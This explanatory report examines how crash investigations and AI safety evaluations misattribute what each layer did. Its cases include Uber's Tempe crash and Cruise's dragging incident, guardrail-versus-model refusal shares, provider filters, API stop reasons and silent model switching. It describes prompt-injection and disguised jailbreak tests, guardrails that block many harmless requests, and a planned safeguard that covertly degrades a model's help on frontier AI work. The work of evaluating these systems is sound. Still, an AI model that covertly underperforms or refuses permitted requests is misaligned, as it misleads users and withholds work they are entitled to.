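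News reports differed in how far they went beyond the findings. Shepardson (2026), in *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*, reported only that the driver had overridden the system. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) drew a cautious conclusion about blame. According to The Next Web's summary, the NTSB said the driver, not the software, had caused the crash.

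The NTSB has not determined the probable cause. When it opened the investigation in June 2026, it expected to publish its final report in 12 to 24 months. NHTSA is investigating separately.

The pedal data are strong evidence that the software did not choose the speed, but they don't explain why the driver pressed the pedal. He might have wanted to go faster, mistaken the accelerator for the brake, or lost consciousness with his foot on it. The Next Web reports that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". These searches fit the first explanation but don't show what he was doing that evening.

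It is also unclear what the other layers did. The woman's family has sued Tesla, claiming in part that the automation failed to detect the end of the road and stop. Even if the system detected it, the driver's input may have taken precedence. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't mention automatic emergency braking, so readers can't tell whether it was available, whether it activated, or whether the fully pressed accelerator prevented it from braking.

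### Tempe, Arizona: a crash that three layers could have prevented

In Katy, a person overrode the automation, but in Tempe the automation was driving and the test driver who was supposed to step in wasn't watching. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added an automated driving system (ADS) it was developing.

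The next day, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault (Jenkins, 2018, *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault for Its Self-Driving Car*). The chief had seen video from the car and thought the collision would have been difficult to avoid. The Drive's *Uber May Not Be at Fault in Fatal Self-Driving Car Accident* reported that the operator described the collision as "like a flash", and that police said the car was doing 38 mph in a 35 mph zone. The limit was actually 45 mph.

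The video made the road look darker than it was. Herzberg becomes visible in the recordings only about two seconds before impact. But investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that people could see much better than the video suggested, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). In a police test, an officer driving the SUV at 5 mph could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet away. The officer knew somebody would be there and was driving slowly, so the task was easier than the operator's, but 637 feet takes almost ten seconds to cover at 45 mph, far longer than the two seconds in the recordings.

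The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* also needed correcting. It repeated the operator's statement that she had been monitoring the ADS's display and had not used either of her phones until after the crash. Investigators later learned that one of her phones had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. In-car video showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads.

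The recorded data allowed the investigators to follow the ADS and the operator side by side.

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Changes its classification between "other", vehicle and bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around her | Looking down |
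| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and starts a one-second pause | Looks up at about 1.0 |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

The automated driving system detected Herzberg early but failed to predict where she was going. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements. It then predicted either that she would stay still or that she would travel along the next lane like a vehicle or a cyclist. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

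Uber built the one-second pause into the ADS because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision within its limits, which included a maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. If it couldn't, it would slow down gradually, even though harder braking might have made the impact less severe.

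These limits mattered because the car still had room to slow down. When the pause began, it was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from where it hit Herzberg. Police estimated that it could slow by about 9 metres per second squared on that road. If full braking had started 0.2 seconds after the pause began, the car would have reached her at roughly 14 mph instead of 39 mph, or it might have missed her because she would have had more time to walk clear.

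A second layer, Volvo's own AEB, was off. Uber and Volvo had arranged for it to switch off whenever the ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. AEB prevented the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

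Volvo's simulation was probably somewhat optimistic. It assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and when the simulated AEB began to brake, the car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the pedestrian function could avoid or mitigate a collision. Still, the problems that had kept AEB off were solvable. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo on a way to prioritise braking commands, and AEB then stayed on during testing.

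The operator was the third layer. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been paying attention. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors, and gave her failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system as the probable cause. But Uber had made the system much more dependent on her by switching off automatic emergency braking and, about five months before the crash, reducing the number of people in each test car from two to one.

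Even with this unusually complete record, investigators could not tell whether the ADS had begun its gradual slowdown before the operator took the wheel, because of a slight communication delay. Her steering ended automated control 0.02 seconds before impact. If only crashes with the automation active at impact were counted as automated, this would be a manual crash, although the ADS had been driving for the previous 19 minutes.

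### San Francisco: a fallback that made things worse

The safety layers in Tempe did too little, whereas in San Francisco, on 2 October 2023, a fallback manoeuvre caused further harm. A Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi also hit her, and the Nissan's driver fled.

The first news reports blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. They drew partly on a fire department statement that rescuers had found a woman pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle. Cruise's executives wanted to correct this, and they had a 14-second video of the Nissan hitting her, but it ended before the robotaxi's last movement. Shortly after midnight, Cruise's communications staff drafted a background statement for reporters, saying that the robotaxi "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck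 pedestrian". These details come from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

The robotaxi did stop 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman, but it began moving again at 1.83 seconds. Koopman (2024) reconstructed this sequence in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, using Quinn Emanuel's report and an accompanying engineering analysis. The software had wrongly identified a side impact, so the car tried to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition, or safe stop. It dragged the woman, who was underneath, about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

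Carrier Management (2024) reported that the engineering analysis found three errors that led the car to move. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and got its own location wrong.

Another fallback then limited the harm, though it didn't detect her either. One wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement. The software detected that the car wasn't moving as it should, entered a degraded mode and slowed to a stop 8.8 seconds after the first impact. Without this fallback, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Remote assistants had connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already pulling over by then, without their advice.

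The fallback in this crash acted and made things worse, so it is not enough to ask, as people usually do, whether a fallback acted. A log that recorded only "minimal risk condition reached" could have made the pullover look like a success. It would also be wrong to say that the degraded mode detected the danger, because it responded to a spinning wheel.

Cruise was right that the Nissan had started the sequence, but that didn't show that the robotaxi's primary layer had worked properly. The woman entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. According to Koopman, braking at that moment would have avoided contact. Instead, the robotaxi sped up slightly and did not send a braking command until 0.25 seconds before impact.

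Cruise's staff learned about the dragging in stages. A contractor at the scene saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the robotaxi had stopped. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath it. By the time Cruise began meeting officials later that day, more than 100 employees knew.

Cruise planned to play the full 45-second video at those meetings without explaining what it showed. In three of them, internet problems probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials saw the whole video and discussed the dragging with Cruise. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise initially told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman.

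Cruise's written reports to NHTSA due after one day and ten days were also incomplete, because they omitted the dragging. Cruise included it in the 30-day report, on 2 November. By then the California DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying it had learned about the dragging from another agency.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intentionally misled regulators, and blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. But its clients were Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview the regulators. A forensic review did not establish which video Cruise had shown the DMV. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman advises readers to assume that both the legal and the engineering reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

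The timeline alone also doesn't show how much of the woman's injury came from the Nissan, the robotaxi's first impact or the pullover. The DMV said the pullover may have caused further injury, whereas Koopman writes that it "undoubtedly" made her injuries much worse. Koopman's view is very plausible, because she was dragged 20 feet under the car.

### Two Teslas that stopped on freeways

Investigators in San Francisco eventually learned why the robotaxi had moved, but it is still unclear why two Teslas were stationary when they were hit in October 2025. On 6 October, a lorry hit a Model 3 that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida. On 31 October, a pickup truck hit another stationary Model 3 on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona. Both Tesla drivers died.

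Early news reports mentioned no driver assistance in either case, according to Gizmodo. The Florida Highway Patrol said it did not know why the first car had stopped. In 2026 Electrek matched both crashes to reports that Tesla had filed with NHTSA. It identified the Florida crash by place, vehicle and time, according to its article *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*. The Next Web's *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* reports that both filings have the same entries: "Verified Engaged", stopped, and a speed of 0 mph.

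These entries don't show what stopped either car. A Level 2 system might have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, which Electrek considers the obvious suspect because Teslas have a history of this. AEB might have done the same. The driver might have fallen ill while the system held the car still. Or the driver might have braked, which would have switched the system off. A car travelling at 65 mph can brake to a stop in about ten seconds, so if another vehicle hit it ten seconds later, the system would have been on until about 20 seconds before the crash, within NHTSA's 30-second window.

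Electrek argues that Tesla's data would settle the matter. The data might well show whether the braking came from the pedal, the Level 2 system or automatic emergency braking. They might not show whether the driver was ill, so a medical examination could matter too. Tesla kept the narrative and the software version out of the public file on the Florida crash as confidential business information, so readers can't tell whether the car was using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving.

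The filings did correct one omission in the early news coverage, which gave readers no reason to suspect that driver assistance was involved. But concluding that the system stopped the car, just because it was engaged, would be the same kind of mistake as in Spring.

### What the cases have in common

The early mistakes favoured different sides. In Spring, Texas, people blamed automation that wasn't driving. In Tempe, the police chief was too quick to excuse Uber. In San Francisco, the first reports left out the Nissan, and Cruise's correction left out the dragging. Being more sceptical of drivers, or of companies, therefore wouldn't fix the problem alone.

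Most of the mistaken accounts also started from something true. The driver's seat in Spring was empty, the video from Tempe was dark, and the robotaxi did stop. People went wrong when they used one observation to infer what happened during a period they had not seen. Such errors are hard to catch by checking facts one at a time, because each fact may be correct.

The missing period was different in each case. In Spring, data from the five seconds before the crash were enough to show that someone was driving. In Tempe, investigators needed about six seconds of data from the ADS, and video of the operator from much earlier in the trip, to see that her last glance down was part of a pattern. In San Francisco, the dragging began almost two seconds after the first impact, so a recording that ended when the car hit the woman would have missed it.

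A layer that is switched off can be especially easy to overlook. The Volvo module that normally recorded what automatic emergency braking (AEB) did had no such data from the Tempe crash. An investigator who didn't know AEB was off might have thought it had failed to detect Herzberg. The remedies would differ, because a detection failure is a problem with the sensors or software, while switching AEB off was a decision by the companies.

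To get more of this evidence from cars, the NTSB recommended in 2026 that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturer automatically of crashes covered by the reporting order. It also asked NHTSA to amend the federal rule on event data recorders for these cars.

These cases don't show how often first accounts are wrong. All of them involved a death or a severe injury, and they are well known partly because the story changed or something remained unexplained. First accounts that turn out to be right rarely get further coverage. To estimate an error rate, researchers would have to choose crashes at random and compare the first account of each with the recorded data, even when nobody had disputed the account.

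## Who produced the refusal: the guardrail or the model?

Someone testing a guardrail can often find out whether the guardrail or the model refused a request by searching a folder of saved answers. But according to Zhang and colleagues, researchers usually publish only a total, which combines the guardrail's blocks with the model's own refusals. When Zhang's team separated the two, they found that one guardrail could account for 0%, about 45% or 99% of a system's refusals, depending on what text the guardrail received.

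The guardrail's fixed sentence replaces the model's answer, so no response can be both a block and a model refusal. After counting the blocks, the researchers had another AI model, GPT-5 mini, judge which of the remaining answers were refusals. They didn't need to query the tested models again, so other researchers could apply the method to saved answers. The method doesn't work for a defence that rewrites requests instead of blocking them, because there are no blocks to count.

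In one test, the guardrail blocked 28 of 100 harmful requests and the model refused 34 of the rest. The guard share (blocks divided by all refusals) was therefore 28/62, or 45%.

The 28 is exact, but the 34 depends on what counts as a refusal, because models sometimes refuse and then partly answer. In the appendix, a separate check for harmful content flagged 13 of the 34 refusals. If those 13 don't count as refusals, the guard share rises to 28/49, or 57%, and the guardrail replaces the model as the main source of refusals.

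### One guardrail in three settings

The guardrail in these tests was WildGuard, which reads only text. The researchers put it in front of two models that accept both text and images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. They ran both models themselves, so no outside provider's filter could interfere. Each test used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark. In some tests they disguised the requests, using two methods.

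| What the guardrail received | Guardrail blocks | Model refusals | Guard share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | All the refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as an attacker would send it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

WildGuard's share was 0% when the request was in an image because a text-only guardrail never receives the image. It blocked all 100 of the same requests when they arrived as undisguised text. To check whether WildGuard was misjudging the images, the researchers also put 200 harmless requests in images. It blocked none of those either, so its verdict was the same whether the request in the image was harmful or harmless.

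The total number of refusals can hide whether the guardrail or the model produced them. When 100 requests were presented in images, InternVL3 refused 91 of them behind a text-only guardrail, which blocked none. Behind GuardReasoner-VL, a guardrail that also processes images, all 100 requests were refused, 99 of them by the guardrail. From the totals alone, most readers would conclude that the two guardrails were about equally good.

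A developer who relied on the 91 could see many more harmful answers after switching from InternVL3 to Pixtral, which refuses far fewer requests. With a text-only guardrail, Pixtral gave harmful answers to about 60 of the 100 image requests, compared with 7 to 9 for InternVL3. With GuardReasoner-VL, Pixtral gave only 2.

The count of 91 refusals is somewhat uncertain, because elsewhere in the appendix InternVL3 refuses only 75 of these image requests with no guardrail. A guardrail that blocks nothing passes every request on unchanged, so it can't have added 16 refusals. The difference presumably comes from variation between runs or from the judging. Either way, a count of model refusals can be off by more than a few points.

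The 99% setting can't occur in a deployed system, where the guardrail receives only what the attacker sends. Researchers testing disguised requests also have the plain request behind each one. If their code gives the guardrail the plain request and the model the disguised one, the guardrail can detect harmful requests much more easily. In this setting, only 1% of requests led to a harmful answer, compared with 25% to 48% when WildGuard received the disguised requests.

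This mistake is easy to make. Zhang and colleagues found that a widely used benchmark stores both versions side by side without marking which is which. However, they did not find a published result that was wrong for this reason.

The mistake matters more for some defences than for others. Zhang and colleagues also tested ECSO, which has a model check its own answer and rewrite it if necessary. ECSO seemed to cut harmful answers by 8 to 38 percentage points when its checks used the plain request. With the disguised request, the changes ranged from a 7-point fall to a 4-point rise, and none was statistically significant.

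The researchers designed the guard share analysis after collecting their first data, which makes it easier to mistake chance for a pattern. They therefore registered predictions and tested them on 20 new combinations of models and settings, and the predictions held. A repeat of the disguised-request tests also gave almost the same number of blocks. But the three-way comparison covers only one guardrail and two fairly small models, so other systems may have quite different shares.

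### How much harm did the blocks prevent?

In the test with the 45% guard share, InternVL3 gave harmful answers to 57 of 100 requests without a guardrail and to 48 with one. The guardrail blocked 28 requests, but harmful answers fell by only 9.

The model would probably have refused many of the blocked requests anyway. If the guardrail had no effect on the answers to the other 72 requests, then 19 of the 28 blocked requests wouldn't have led to harmful answers without it. The model might have given useless answers to some of these 19 instead of refusing, but that would probably have been rare, because only 3 of the 72 answers it gave were neither harmful nor refusals.

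The figure of 19 is uncertain because it comes from subtracting totals. Zhang and colleagues don't report what the model did with each of the 28 requests without the guardrail. The fall in harmful answers from 57 to 48 is also not statistically significant. When they repeated the test, harmful answers fell from 61 to 45, which would mean that 12 of the 28 blocks, not 19, prevented no harm.

The gap between share and effect can be much wider. The next table gives results for undisguised text requests, including some for Llama Guard 3, another text-only guardrail.

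| Guardrail and model | Blocks | Guard share | Harmful answers without guardrail | Harmful answers with guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, Pixtral | 100 | 100% | 45 | 0 |
| WildGuard, InternVL3 | 100 | 100% | 5 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3, InternVL3 | 81 | 84% | 5 | 5 |

With InternVL3, Llama Guard 3 produced 84% of the refusals but did not change the number of harmful answers, because InternVL3 refused 96 of the 100 requests on its own. WildGuard produced all the refusals with both models, but it prevented 45 harmful answers from Pixtral and only 5 from InternVL3.

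A different study makes it possible to count exactly how many blocks were redundant. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) first saved a small model's answers to 970 requests, 720 of which were labelled harmful. They then scored every request with a guardrail called Jev and worked out which ones it would have blocked. Because every request has both a guardrail verdict and a model answer, their totals for the harmful requests are enough to fill in a complete table of verdicts against answers.

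| | Model answers | Model refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail blocks | 510 | 188 | 698 |
| Guardrail lets through | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Total | 527 | 193 | 720 |

The guard share is 698/703, or 99%, even though Jev received only what a deployed guardrail would receive, so a very high share does not prove that a test is flawed. But in 188 of the 698 blocks, more than a quarter, the model would have refused anyway.

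The same table shows how much the order of the layers matters here. If the system had run the model first and applied the guardrail only to requests the model did not refuse, the guardrail would have blocked 510 requests, a share of 73%. The same 17 requests would have been answered, with both layers unchanged.

Some of those 17 answers may have been harmless, because the researchers counted as an answer any response that a keyword search didn't recognise as a refusal. When one researcher read 40 of the answers that the model gave without a guardrail, 34 were harmful.

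In another version of the system, Jev also reviewed some of the model's answers before the user saw them. It never reviewed refusals, so each of its 13 blocks changed what the user received. Without this review, the system would have answered 47 harmful requests instead of 40, but it would have refused only 4 harmless requests instead of 10.

Researchers who can't save results for both layers can remove one and run the test again. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a test for a system with several defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker supplies text that a model may follow as instructions. None of 5,000 attacks caused a leak with every defence in place, but 23 did when the filter on the model's output was removed. The output filter also stopped every attack when it was the only defence, so the other defences made no difference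 to the number of leaks while it was working. They do seem to have kept the 23 leaks minor when it was gone.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A guardrail that blocked everything would prevent every harmful answer and have a guard share of 100%, so neither result means much without a test on harmless requests.

Zhang and colleagues ran this test with two sets of 100 harmless requests, one ordinary and one chosen to be hard to tell from harmful requests. These are the results for text.

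| Guardrail | Harmful requests blocked | Ordinary harmless requests blocked | Difficult harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100 | 13 | 78 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81 | 1 | 10 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 99 | 14 | 76 |

WildGuard blocked every harmful request, but it also blocked 78 difficult harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 missed 19 harmful requests and caused far fewer unnecessary refusals. Which guardrail is better depends partly on the model behind it. InternVL3 would refuse most of the harmful requests that Llama Guard 3 missed, but it can't answer harmless requests that a guardrail blocks before they reach it.

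Guard share can be calculated for unnecessary refusals too. Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested 250 harmless requests with Jev as an input guardrail, and counted 27 refusals. Jev blocked 24 of these requests, and the other 3 were attributed to the model, although one was a harmless answer about pineapples joining political parties that the keyword search misclassified. A developer who wants fewer unnecessary refusals from this system should start with the guardrail, since retraining the model could remove only two or three.

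### Filters that belong to someone else

Cloud providers often put their own filters around the models they host, so a system that looks undefended may include a filter that the evaluator didn't install.

*ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) traced what stopped each attack on teams of AI models that pass work to one another. The attacks were instructions hidden in the results of software tools or in stored notes. The ChannelGuard safeguard is a set of checks that the developer adds at the points where text moves from one part of the system to another. The table shows the outcomes of 90 attacks on each version of three of the systems.

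| System | Stopped by ChannelGuard | Stopped by provider's filter | Credited to the model | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, without ChannelGuard | 0 | 54 | 36 | 0 |
| GPT-5, with ChannelGuard | 32 | 22 | 36 | 0 |
| Llama, without ChannelGuard | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Llama, with ChannelGuard | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen, without ChannelGuard | 0 | 0 | 84 | 6 |
| Qwen, with ChannelGuard | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

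With Llama, every attack failed with or without ChannelGuard, but adding it moved all the credit from the model to the new checks. With GPT-5, a filter run by the cloud provider, Microsoft Azure, produced 54 of the supposedly undefended system's 90 safe outcomes. Hossain and colleagues call this kind of protection "borrowed safety" because a developer could lose it by changing the model or provider.

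Hossain and colleagues credited the model whenever neither ChannelGuard nor a provider's filter had acted. Some of that credit probably belongs to the verifier, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the systems used to rate the other models' work. The detailed results show that in 59 of the 84 cases credited to Qwen, the verifier had flagged something as unsafe and the system had ended with a refusal. The same was true of 22 of the 90 cases credited to Llama without ChannelGuard.

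The rule for assigning credit also favours ChannelGuard. The researchers' program checks for a ChannelGuard block before it checks for one by the provider's filter. If both occurred in the same run, ChannelGuard gets the credit even if the provider's filter acted first.

A provider's filter can distort tests of ability as well as tests of safety. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of questions hidden in stories, a content filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts to test Claude Fable 5.1. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 that got through. If the researchers had counted the blocks as wrong answers, the filter would have lowered the model's score to about 2%.

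Some blocks are harder to spot. When Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one type of disguised request, the provider's filter returned empty responses to 82–93% of these requests. Their judge counted empty responses as refusals, so the model appeared almost perfectly safe. The researchers recognised the problem and excluded those results from the affected analysis.

Other evaluations treat provider blocks in different ways. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) labels a block by Azure's filter "REFUSE" but keeps a flag showing that the filter was responsible. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that work with both text and images, separates refusals by the system from refusals by the model.

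*BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark for biomedical safety, takes a more informative approach. It counts a blocked request as one that disclosed nothing, because that is how the deployed system behaves. It also reports how often blocks occurred and repeats the analysis without the blocked requests. Readers can then see how the whole system performed and how much the result depends on the filter. The second analysis still doesn't show how the model would perform without the filter, because the blocked requests may be the ones it would have handled worst.

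The AI model that grades the answers can also refuse. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) used a model to grade 8,003 answers for harmfulness, and the model refused to grade 240 of them. Another grader judged 167 of those 240 to be harmful. Counting the first grader's refusals as safe answers would have understated the attacks' success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the defences tested.

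### When a layer records no blocks

A layer may block nothing because it is useless or because it had nothing to block. In *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors*, Maiorano (2026) tested a programming tutor that students might try to trick into giving complete solutions. One of its four layers searches for suspicious phrases, one checks the format of the tutor's output, and one keeps the student's text separate from the tutor's instructions. The remaining layer monitors the whole session for repeated blocks or rapid requests, which could mean that a student is rewording the same request until it works.

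In a test with 369 attacks, the phrase search alone blocked 112 and the full system blocked 198. The session monitor blocked none because the test sent each request separately, so there was no session to monitor. Maiorano explains this and plans to test the monitor with real sessions. But a developer who saw only a chart of blocks per layer might remove the monitor as useless, although nobody had tested it.

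A layer's count may also be low because earlier layers stopped the attacks first (sequential truncation). In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, ChannelGuard's check on stored notes blocked all 30 attacks with Qwen and all 30 with Llama, but only 2 of 30 with GPT-5. Azure's filter had already stopped 22 of the other 28.

Sometimes a count of zero blocks does mean that a safeguard failed. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards, and one that looks for unusual fragments of text blocked none of the 300 prompts it received, 100 from each of three kinds of attack. A more sensitive setting might have caught some, but at the setting they used, the safeguard added no protection against these attacks.

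The same researchers also tested a filter that looks for improbable sequences of words. It blocked every prompt in one kind of attack and none in the other two, so testing only one kind would have made the filter look either perfect or useless.

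## What do users of AI products see when a safeguard acts?

Programmers who use Claude in their own software get a "stop reason" with each response, a value that shows why the output ended. One of the seven possible values is "refusal". Anthropic's API, the interface this software uses, returns it when a safety classifier, a type of guardrail, blocks a request or cuts off an answer. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists the model's own refusals separately, as ordinary text. Someone who counted "refusal" values to find out how often the model refused would therefore be counting the guardrail's blocks instead.

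Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* adds to the confusion by summarising the value as "Claude declined to respond", although it later explains that safety classifiers produce that value. When the model itself writes a refusal, the response presumably gets "end_turn", the value for any answer that finishes naturally.

OpenAI's API returns "content_filter" when its filters have removed content. According to a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *Why do models block normal requests as out-of-policy content?*, a model refusal can appear in a separate field, while a blocked request produces an error with the code 400.

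| What happened | Anthropic's API | OpenAI's API |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused | Ordinary text | Ordinary text, or text in a separate refusal field |
| A check blocked the request | "refusal" with no text, or a 400 error | A 400 error |
| A filter cut off the answer | "refusal", possibly with partial text | "content_filter" |

Anthropic's classifier blocks arrive with the code 200, which means success on the web. Software that watches only for errors will therefore miss them.

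The same stop reason covers blocks before and during an answer, so to tell them apart, a programmer has to check whether any text arrived. Anthropic tells programmers to discard partial text, although that text may show whether the model had started to help or to refuse.

In September 2025, a "refusal" came with no reason. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the API now gives a category: cybersecurity, biology, development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, or other harms. The category can be empty.

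Users' bills give some indication of how reliable the categories are. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, but only in the biology, AI development and reasoning categories, where it says false positives are lowest. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage, presumably because more of those blocks are mistakes.

### Blocks that depend on the account

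A safeguard can also act because of what someone did earlier. OpenAI's API returns the error "cyber_policy" when OpenAI has temporarily revoked access to a model because suspicious activity passed a threshold. For customers whose data OpenAI doesn't retain, the same code can also mean that OpenAI flagged a single request, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. Their programmers can't tell from the code alone whether to change the request or appeal to regain access. Sending an obviously harmless request would help, because it should fail only if access has been revoked.

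The person who gets the error may not have done anything suspicious. If a company doesn't give OpenAI a separate identifier for each user, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation, so an employee can lose access because of a colleague's requests.

People using OpenAI's products directly had a similar problem. In June 2026 OpenAI explained that Codex, its programming agent, might display a message about additional safety checks, followed by "This content can't be shown" if the answer failed them. The request, the answer, or a large number of recent requests that OpenAI considered risky could trigger the checks. In the last case, the checks might apply to everything the person asked, including questions unrelated to security or biology.

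By July, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* had been shortened and no longer explained the account-level checks. OpenAI may have removed the checks, or only the explanation. A user whose harmless question took unusually long could have found a possible reason in the June version, but not in the July one.

Anthropic also considers what it calls "account trust signals" when refining its safeguards. The safeguards might therefore treat the same request differently when it comes from different accounts, and users couldn't tell why from the category.

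### The same apology from a filter or a model

In 2025 a customer who had turned off the filters for OpenAI's models on Microsoft Azure still received the message "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request." Jha (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support site, replied that the model itself had "likely" refused.

In April 2026 another customer asked what a company does and got almost the same apology, which again didn't identify the filter. LaBossiere (2026) reported in *Content filters hitting with no explanation despite being set to annotate only* that the response gave "content_filter" as its reason, but the field for filter details was empty. LaBossiere had already set one filter to label text without blocking it, so it was unclear which filter had acted.

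Software can use finer labels. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, has separate stop reasons for a content filter, a guardrail policy and a classifier's refusal. But it can only pass on distinctions that the company running the model makes.

### When a different model answers

After a block, the user sometimes gets an answer from another model instead of a refusal. In Claude's apps, if a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 or Fable 5.1, the app normally reruns it on a less capable Opus model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the user sees a notice and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead.

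A fallback is weak evidence that the user asked for something dangerous. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it told programmers in a guide that the model would fall back for "every topic related to biology and cybersecurity". Even so, Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reports that the company's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions.

The user may not have written the text that caused the switch. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers also check files, search results, stored memories and content from connected services. Someone who asks for a summary of a long document could trigger the cybersecurity classifier with a paragraph they haven't read. The notice tells them the model changed, but they may have to work out which passage caused the switch.

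Programmers have to set up switching themselves. Anthropic advised those using the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write software that retried blocked requests on Sonnet 4. The API can now handle the retries for most newer models, and it adds a marker naming the model that declined, the model that took over and the category of the block. In June 2026 the API didn't report the category if a fallback model answered, according to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute.

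Counting these markers still undercounts the fallback model's answers. After a switch, the API keeps a record for about an hour of which model answered, and it can send later requests in the conversation straight to that model. Suppose a classifier blocks the third message in a ten-message conversation and the fallback model answers the rest. The fallback model wrote eight answers, but only the first of them has a marker. The other seven can be identified from different fields. Nobody learns whether the classifier would have blocked those seven requests, because the original model never received them.

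How busy the service is can also affect whether the user gets an answer. If the fallback model has reached its usage limit, the API returns the original refusal. The classifier would have made the same decision at a quieter time, but the user is more likely to think the request was forbidden.

### Switches that users had to discover

Codex users in early 2026 had much less information. On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and warned in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that its monitoring might affect legitimate security work. A week later, a paying user noticed that Codex had become slower and felt different, turned on detailed logs, and found that an older model, GPT-5.2, was answering. The discussion *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) includes the log entry.

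Without the log, users could not tell from slowness alone whether their requests had been rerouted. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, another user found the new model about three times slower than its predecessor and wondered whether heavy demand was the cause. It may well have been. A later post in the thread repeats, without naming a source, a promise that Codex would notify users when it rerouted their requests.

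*Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, an independent guide (Vaughan, 2026), reports that by April Codex displayed a notice, and programmers could also check the model's name in the API's response logs. Repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute all requests from an account, so a person might get weaker answers about a web page because of earlier work on a password system.

In June OpenAI described a different arrangement, in which users could choose to retry a delayed request on a faster but less capable model. It promised that Codex would not "silently switch models through this control", but that promise covers only the retry button. In July Vaughan (2026) still described a classifier that sent risky requests from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5.2.

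Anthropic went further with Fable 5 and planned a safeguard that users were not supposed to notice. It applied to work on frontier AI development, such as designing chips or systems for training large models. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the description in the model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety. Fable 5 would keep answering, but Anthropic would make it less effective by changing the prompt, altering the model's internal computations or using a small amount of additional training. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

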